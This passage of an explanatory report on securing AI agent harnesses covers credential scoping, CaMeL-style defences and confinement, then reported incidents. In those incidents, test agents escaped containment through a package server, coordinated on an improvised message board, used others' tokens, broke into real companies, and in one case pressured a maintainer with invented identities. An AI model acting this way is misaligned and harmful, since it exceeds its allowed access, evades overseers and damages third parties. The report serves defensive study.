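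Designers can also give read and write access to separate identities. The agent gets a read-only credential, and a component that never runs the model's code holds the credential that can write. The example workflow for the Codex GitHub Action does this with two jobs. Anthropic says an agent with read-only access to a database is suitable for far wider use than one that can write to a live system. Read-only access protects the data from changes, but the agent can still disclose what it reads.

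### Two tokens compared

Suppose a company has 40 repositories and wants an agent to fix a bug in one of them. It could use a token that lasts 90 days and can write to all 40, or one that lasts an hour and can write only to the repository with the bug. The first token allows 86,400 repository-hours of access (90 days is 2,160 hours, times 40 repositories), compared with one repository-hour for the second.

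| What goes wrong | 90 days, 40 repositories | One hour, one repository |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the token halfway through its life | 45 days of access to 40 repositories | 30 minutes of access to one |
| Someone finds the token in a log the day after its issue | It works for another 89 days unless the company revokes it | It has expired |
| An injected instruction misuses the token through a broker during the task | It can change any of the 40 | It can change one |
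| The company investigates afterwards | It has to check 40 repositories | It has to check one |

The ratio of 86,400 to one exaggerates the difference in likely damage, because an attacker can add malicious code in a few seconds and the one repository may be the company's most valuable. The third row is the most important one for a harness with a good broker. If the token never enters the sandbox, nobody there can copy it. The shorter lifetime then makes little difference, because an injected instruction works just as well in the first hour of a 90-day token as in the only hour of a one-hour token. The narrow scope still protects the other 39 repositories.

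The one-hour token also has drawbacks. A task that runs longer than an hour needs a new token, and a task that turns out to involve a second repository fails until somebody grants access. The company also needs a trusted component to issue the tokens. That component's own credential is more powerful than any token it issues, so the credential has to stay outside the sandbox.

### Whose identity should the agent use?

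An agent can have its own account, or it can act as its user and inherit the user's permissions. The choice affects what the agent can do and what the service's records show.

The main argument for a separate account is that the agent rarely needs everything its user can reach. A developer may have access to the company's payroll system, but an agent that fixes bugs shouldn't. A separate account also lets the company disable the agent without locking out the developer, and distinguish their actions in its logs. If the agent used the developer's account, the logs wouldn't show whether the developer or an injected instruction was responsible for an incident.

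The argument for using the user's permissions is that companies have already decided what each employee may do. An agent that acts as its user can't exceed those limits, and nobody has to design new ones. A separate account can be worse if many people share the agent, because the account's permissions have to cover everyone's work. An employee who can't open a document might then get the agent to open it for them, which would make the agent a confused deputy even without an outside attacker.

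Cowork combines the two by giving the virtual machine a limited session token in place of the user's login. Anthropic thinks the wider answer may also combine them. It mentions a project on agent identity and authorization at NIST, the US standards institute, and guidance from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre, on adopting AI agents. Anthropic still calls for common identity standards, so companies can't yet rely on every service to handle agents the same way.

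Most harnesses are safest when each request identifies both the agent and the person it is working for, and the service allows only what both may do. The agent then can't use one employee's access on behalf of another, and it doesn't gain all of an employee's permissions. If a service recognises only one identity per request, a broker could check the other's permissions.

### Approving one exact request

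Some actions are serious enough to need a person's approval, even when the credential is narrow. Users approve almost everything when requests are frequent, so a harness should ask only about actions that matter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes three levels. An agent can read open data after a basic check of where the request's data came from. A change within the user's own environment needs a quick confirmation if it involves untrusted data. Sending email, transferring money and other irreversible or outwardly visible actions need full checks and stronger approval. This is a sensible starting point, but Tallam and Miller didn't test the levels on working agents.

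An approval protects the user only if the harness then does exactly what the user approved. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a design that enforces this. In their example, an agent reads an invoice and sends it to a manager:

1. A trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date.
2. The agent proposes sending the referenced invoice to the manager's address.
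3. The gateway adds the identity of the caller and the session, writes all the details in a fixed format, and uses a secret key to calculate a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
4. A policy engine approves or refuses that digest. Some actions also need the user's confirmation.
5. A separate executor, the only component that can send email, recalculates the digest and checks that the approval is recent and unused. It then retrieves the invoice and sends it.

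If the agent changes the recipient after step 4, the digest no longer matches and the executor refuses. The agent can have the invoice sent without reading all of it, much as it could use a credential behind a broker, though it learns whatever the summary contains.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. On AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, it cut the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from about 70% to 61%. On a second benchmark, which measures leaks of private data, the leak rate fell from 93.95% to 3.23%. Another defence, Faramesh, blocked every attack on a third benchmark but left the leak rate at 93.95%, so controlling what an agent does doesn't necessarily control what it learns. SecureClaw can't correct a policy that is too loose, and will carry out a harmful request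 that the policy allows.

### GitHub's staged writes

GitHub Agentic Workflows put the limits on reading and writing in a fixed order. The agent finishes its work before anything changes in the repository:

1. Before the run, a compiler divides the workflow into stages. For each one, it sets which components are active, whether they can read or write, what data they produce and which later stages can use that data.
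2. The agent starts with read-only access to GitHub, through a tool server.
3. When it wants to open a pull request or post a comment, it calls a second tool server, named safe outputs. This server stores the request in a buffer and changes nothing on GitHub.
4. The agent exits.
5. GitHub's fixed checks limit the kind and number of requests and clean their content, for example by removing web addresses.
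6. Only requests that pass every check go on to the next stage.

The checks run after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't see which requests they reject and try a different wording in the same run. The checks can also cover the whole batch at once, which makes it easy to limit the number of requests.

Staging doesn't suit every task. An agent can't open an issue, read the reply and respond to it in a single run if its writes happen only after it exits. The form of a request is also easier to check than its purpose. A pull request with a subtle security hole can pass every check, so somebody still has to review the code before merging it.

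GitHub planned further controls based on whether data came from a public or private repository and on its author's role there. These controls require tracking where data came from, which is also central to a more ambitious design from Google DeepMind.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates the choice of actions from the data those actions process. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work but never sees untrusted content, which is read by a quarantined model that can't call tools.

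Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program. An instruction in the email to forward the user's files can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the steps without reading the email.

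The attacker could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the email is also tagged as coming from an untrusted source. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. For example, a policy may allow email only to trusted recipients, and the interpreter can prompt the user about an unknown one. CaMeL's tags are called capabilities, but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities give access to objects.

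Reports of CaMeL's first results on AgentDojo differ. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that it solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, while Tallam and Miller give 67%. Later tests show a larger drop in completed tasks when CaMeL's policies are on. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. Without policies, it completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With policies, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 different tasks.

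Garby and colleagues also found that the separation stops many attacks by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never call. Their own system, which lets a plan mark some untrusted data as acceptable, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When a user bases a payment on an untrusted file, tracking the source of the data can't show whether the payment is the right one.

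CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, all using CaMeL. One read a database, another sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The coordinator put a summary of the database records into its instructions to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole text as a trusted request. An instruction hidden in the database then caused the messaging agent to email the records to an outsider. The fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks tool output from entering the instructions.

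In their wider test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the repair. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for nearly all the successful attacks, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that in a large trial, stronger attacks adapted to the target succeeded against every leading model. Since a strong model has little room to improve on this benchmark, the main reason to use CaMeL with one is its guarantee about which actions can run. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. These tests used no data policies, so the results don't include the extra burden that Garby and colleagues measured.

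Coding is difficult for CaMeL because the next step often depends on what a test prints, and the planner has to anticipate the possible results without seeing them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this kind of planning with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also manipulate which branch of the plan the agent followed, for example by using a fake cookie notice to trigger a branch that the planner had written for real ones.

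Writing the plan first also lets software check it before anything happens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to CaMeL. One of its rules requires a security agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan beforehand and, if it finds one without the approval, returns it to the planner for correction. It simplifies loops to do this, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

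### The confinement problem

CaMeL tries to control where information goes after a program has received it, a problem computer scientists have studied for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, and who wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking access to the customer's other files doesn't protect this data, because the program needs it to do its job.

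Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three groups. The program can store the data where the program's owner can read it later. It can hide the data in a message it is supposed to send, such as the bill for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, which is something not intended for communication. For instance, a program can signal by varying how hard it works the processor, and another program can pick up the signal by measuring the machine's speed. The signal may be slow and noisy, but careful encoding can still get the data through.

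Forbidding all contact with other programs would prevent these leaks, but Lampson calls that rule "quite impractical". He instead proposes letting the customer determine everything the program puts into a permitted channel. If that is too burdensome, the customer can limit how much information the channel carries. A program that can only answer yes or no once per run reveals at most one bit each time, so leaking a random 128-bit key would take at least 128 runs. Coding agents write many paragraphs, and a single paragraph can reveal the whole key in one run.

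CaMeL has small covert leaks. Garby and colleagues show that its interpreter can miss information revealed by a step that a program skips, because it updates tags only for the steps that run. CaMeL also retries after some failures, and whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. Each such result reveals very little, but the results of many retries can together reveal the whole secret. Tallam and Miller list other signals, including the number of times a loop runs and the time a task takes. They suggest capping loops that depend on private data and padding operations to a constant duration, which would slow the agent down.

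Credentials are easier to protect from such leaks than most private data. An agent needs to use a token but doesn't need to read it, so a harness can keep every copy away from the untrusted side. The harness can't do the same with an email the agent has to summarize or source code it has to repair. It can only restrict who might receive such data and how much gets out.

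## What published escapes and leaks show

Even a harness that keeps every copy of a credential away from the untrusted side depends on the boundary between the two. Published failures show how such boundaries fail and which credentials the untrusted side can then reach.

### Older escapes through shared components

In February 2019, the maintainers of runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers, disclosed a serious flaw that let a malicious container break out of its isolation from the host. The program runs on the host with superuser rights and briefly enters each container, and a malicious container could tamper with it to gain those rights. An attacker could then read the secrets of every other container on the host and any cloud credentials the host held. The repaired version of runc works from a protected copy of itself.

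Four years earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had disclosed a flaw called VENOM in QEMU, free software that emulates hardware for virtual machines. The flaw was in the virtual floppy disk controller, which dated from 2004 and which hardly anyone still needed. An attacker with administrator rights in one virtual machine could run code in the QEMU process on the host, and might then reach neighbouring machines and their secrets. QEMU's developers fixed the flaw.

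In March 2025, the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers were escaping Chrome's sandbox on Windows through a flaw in the code that sandboxed processes use to communicate with the rest of the browser. They could then run spyware under the victim's account, with access to the same files as the victim's other programs. Google fixed Chrome within days, and Mozilla found and fixed a similar flaw in Firefox.

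In all three cases, the attacker gained the rights of the component that failed, which were much broader than those of the code in the sandbox. The attacker could therefore steal credentials stored outside the sandbox on the same host. That is a good reason to keep the most valuable credentials on a different machine.

### Project settings that ran too early

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there, and nothing in the folder should be able to run until they agree. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that broke this rule. In the most direct case, a developer copied a stranger's repository to review a pull request. Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, before it asked about trust, and those settings could make it run a command the stranger had written.

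The command would normally have run with the developer's own permissions, so it could have read the credentials in the home directory. The model played no part in this, so even one that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference. Claude Code's command sandbox wouldn't have helped either, because it doesn't cover such commands.

Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or runs a project's configuration. This would have stopped the attacks, as would running the whole harness in a virtual machine with no credentials in it. The fix still relies on the user's judgement, and a developer who has just downloaded a project to review it will probably agree.

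### The prompt an employee pasted

In the February 2026 phishing exercise at Anthropic, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This didn't involve an escape, because Claude Code could read the credentials file and connect to the outside address. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably one well-written prompt worked, but it is little evidence of how often employees would fall for such an email. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

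Either hiding the credentials folder or limiting outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer. Hiding the folder is more dependable because, as the Cowork file-upload case showed, data can also leave through an approved address. The exercise led Anthropic to adopt a design rule of containing the agent's environment before trying to steer the model.

When the investigators later shared the prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack and could encounter it. The investigators added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

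### OpenAI's package server

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The models were looking for answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

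According to OpenAI's technical report, each test ran in a container without direct internet access. Agents often need software packages, so OpenAI ran Artifactory, JFrog's commercial package server, inside its research network and let the containers download packages from it. Artifactory could fetch things from outside the network, so it became the agents' main way out.

Many containers shared one Artifactory login. In May, agents began using it to leave notes for one another on the server, which didn't require exploiting a flaw. In late June, agents combined the shared login with a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the server. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July, after the server stopped working. It removed the shared login from new containers, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through Artifactory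 again. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their improvised message board.

The agents obtained several kinds of credential, for different reasons:

| Credential | Where it was | Why agents could get it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory login | The agents' own containers | OpenAI supplied it for downloading packages | The message board and, with a flaw, administrator rights |
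| Hugging Face users' tokens | The public internet | Somebody had exposed them | Those users' accounts, with permission to write |
| Hugging Face's production credentials | Servers that process uploaded datasets | Those servers also opened strangers' files | Cloud storage, clusters, private code, the company's VPN and messaging |
| Artifactory's signing key | The server, and later files left there by agents | Agents had taken over the server, and the files needed no login | New administrator credentials on demand |
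| OpenAI's cloud tokens | The systems around Artifactory | A known Linux flaw and excessive permissions | Services for managing secrets, identities and software builds |

OpenAI could have kept the shared login out of the containers by holding it in a separate proxy, much as its Codex GitHub Action does with an API key. If that proxy had allowed only package downloads, agents couldn't have used the login to leave notes. But hiding the login wouldn't have prevented the July escape, which began after OpenAI had removed the login. The containers could still reach a server with unknown flaws and a connection to the outside.

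No harness could have hidden the users' tokens, because they were already public. One agent found 14 of them in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for others to use. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also used exposed credentials to enter accounts at four other services. Nothing could have prevented this except the owners revoking the tokens or a working limit on outgoing connections.

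A stolen signing key can undo the replacement of other secrets. A server uses this key to mark its login tokens as genuine, so anyone with a copy can make new ones. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the key material that earlier agents had left behind and made themselves administrators again. Revoking the old tokens can't stop this, so the server's owner has to replace the key itself and find every copy.

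That same day, other agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from an Artifactory container into its host machine, and then into part of OpenAI's cloud systems. In his notes on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison attributes part of this access to service accounts with more permissions than they needed. OpenAI says it found no effect on customer data.

OpenAI responded by removing Artifactory from this research environment, requiring the containers' work to run in microVMs, and cutting off nearly all outgoing traffic. Its new design puts two independent layers of network limits on high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Neither the code nor a compromised service should be able to change these limits. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered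 Hugging Face's systems.

Outsiders have checked only some of this. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the models' behaviour. Redwood Research says the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the planned repairs were outside the review's scope. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its main findings.

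### What Hugging Face's servers could reach

Hugging Face's servers process datasets that anyone can upload. The company intended that these datasets wouldn't run as code, and that a fault in one processing server wouldn't spread to its other systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a malicious dataset ran code on a server through two flaws in the processing software. The intruder then took control of a machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't yet know that OpenAI's models were responsible.

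A server that opens strangers' files belongs on the untrusted side, like the code an agent runs or the OpenSSH child process that reads network data. Yet these servers had production credentials in their environment, so an agent could obtain some of those credentials even before it could run commands there. According to OpenAI, its agents eventually ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from a single server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

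Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had taken and began replacing others as a precaution. It also had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, many of them full of attack code. The safeguards on commercial AI models blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from reaching an outside model provider.

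### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real companies. All three occurred in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The test environment was supposed to be sealed, and the prompt told Claude it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach those systems.

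| Model | What it got into | Credentials it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Application and infrastructure credentials |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company whose scanner installed malicious software that Claude had published | The company's own credentials, which opened more of its systems |
| An internal research model | An unrelated company's web application | Credentials on an exposed debugging page |

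The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so the secrets there weren't at risk. The credentials belonged to organizations unconnected to the test. Opus 4.7 also reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Of the three models, only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

A verified block on internet traffic would have prevented all three cases. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to use one. By default, a test environment's only outbound connection should be to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the environment. Testers should check these restrictions before every evaluation, and a monitor should be able to end a run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic has also moved its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation.

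### Britain's deliberate internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

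Virtual machines kept the agents out of AISI's other systems, although no agent tried to get past them. The assumption that agents would use the internet only to download tools was wrong. Most of the credentials involved were ones the agents had created for themselves. One agent opened GitHub accounts and left public instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and followed. Hiding AISI's own secrets couldn't have prevented that.

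AISI ended the runs within an hour of the first alert. It is adding detailed network rules and live monitoring to these exercises, and testers will have to justify internet access each time. Its investigation found no real-world harm, but in several cases only an attentive person had prevented it.

### Does misconfiguration explain the incidents?

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports a similar view from security experts, who stressed operational controls and identity management. If harness and operational failures were the whole explanation, careful configuration would be enough to keep secrets from models.

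Misconfiguration explains the network failure in Anthropic's cases, but it doesn't fit OpenAI's. OpenAI made avoidable mistakes, including the shared login and the excessive permissions, but its agents also found several flaws in Artifactory that nobody had known about, so an administrator couldn't have configured them away. Willison (2026) reports that the release notes for a repaired version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. AISI's open connection was deliberate, although errors in some task prompts may have made the agents' behaviour worse.

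Anthropic revised its explanation in a later assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It also faulted the models for tending to explain away signs that the internet was real and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

The evidence is most worrying for Mythos 5. When researchers reran parts of its session with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. In a simulation of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to reproduce the problem, so these figures aren't estimates for ordinary use.

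Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The first search had missed the relevant set of transcripts. A much larger search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and that is very likely correct. A misconfiguration gave the models an opening, and they used it to break in. A forgotten key or open port in a harness is therefore more dangerous than it was when only a test script was likely to find it.

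Monitoring can't fully make up for the opening. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Its live blocking monitors did reliably catch the behaviour in tests.

### Models that look for credentials

AI laboratories have also seen models search for credentials in more routine settings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, describes two examples from the company's own use. When asked to work on GitHub without a login, the model found and used a token it had identified as someone else's. In the other case, it used a Slack token it found on the computer to send a message from the user's account. Anthropic also says that Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, searched for users' credentials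 by examining running processes.

These individual examples don't establish how often this happens. In the Opus 4.6 cases, the model was doing a routine task that needed a login it didn't have, with no attacker or security test involved. Mythos 5 behaved similarly on a larger scale when it needed a phone number to register an email address and tried to buy one using credentials for online payment services. When that failed, it found an email provider that didn't ask for a number.

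Training may encourage this. OpenAI found that its research model had earned rewards in training for getting around broken or missing tools, in one case by giving itself superuser rights. Such probing became more frequent during one of the model's training runs. Tasks that can't be solved honestly seem to make it worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

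In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving the same models Codex's system prompt and production harness reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level. That is encouraging for ordinary users, but a developer who writes their own harness with a short prompt may be closer to the original test conditions than to Codex.

### Standard and custom components

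From its own products, Anthropic concludes that standard isolation software held while the parts it had built itself failed. It advises designers to be wary of custom components because attackers have tested the standard ones for far longer. The wider record supports this only in part:

| Component | Origin | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor, hypervisors and system-call filters at Anthropic | Standard | Isolation | Held |
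| Modal's cloud platform | Commercial | Isolation | Held, although an agent controlled a customer's container |
| runc, QEMU and Chrome's sandbox | Standard | Starting containers, emulating hardware, isolating web pages | Failed through unknown flaws |
| Linux kernel at OpenAI | Standard | Runs and separates programs | Failed through a known flaw |
| Artifactory at OpenAI | Commercial | Distributing packages | Failed through unknown flaws |
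| Claude Code's trust check | Custom | Asking for consent | Settings ran before the question |
| Cowork's network filter | Custom | Limiting destinations | Let files out through an approved address |

A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left an application open to anyone. OpenAI's agents gained superuser rights inside that customer's container, but Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation weren't compromised. This is good evidence that standard isolation works, because it comes from outside Anthropic and involves highly capable models.

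Artifactory is the clearest counterexample. It is a mature product, but it is meant to supply packages to developers who mostly have permission to use it. OpenAI made it part of a security boundary by placing it between hostile code and the internet. So it matters whether a component's makers designed it to withstand the code it will face, as well as whether it is standard. A package server, a log collector or a build cache may be excellent software and still be a weak security boundary.

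The kernel flaw shows that even components designed for isolation need to be updated promptly. They also need a second barrier behind them. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained superuser rights on the virtual machine around its container, but the outgoing network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet. The agent later got around those controls through Artifactory.

The published cases come from organizations that noticed a problem and chose, or felt obliged, to describe it. Boundaries that hold are rarely reported, so these cases can't show how often boundaries fail. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautions that the first two disclosures, nine days apart, don't establish a pattern across the industry. The laboratory tests were also unusual, since the models were asked to attack computers and the usual safeguards were absent. The study of leaking agent skills drew a random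 sample, so it is a better guide to how common ordinary leaks are.

There are probably other cases that nobody has found. Anthropic reached two of the three companies that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion.
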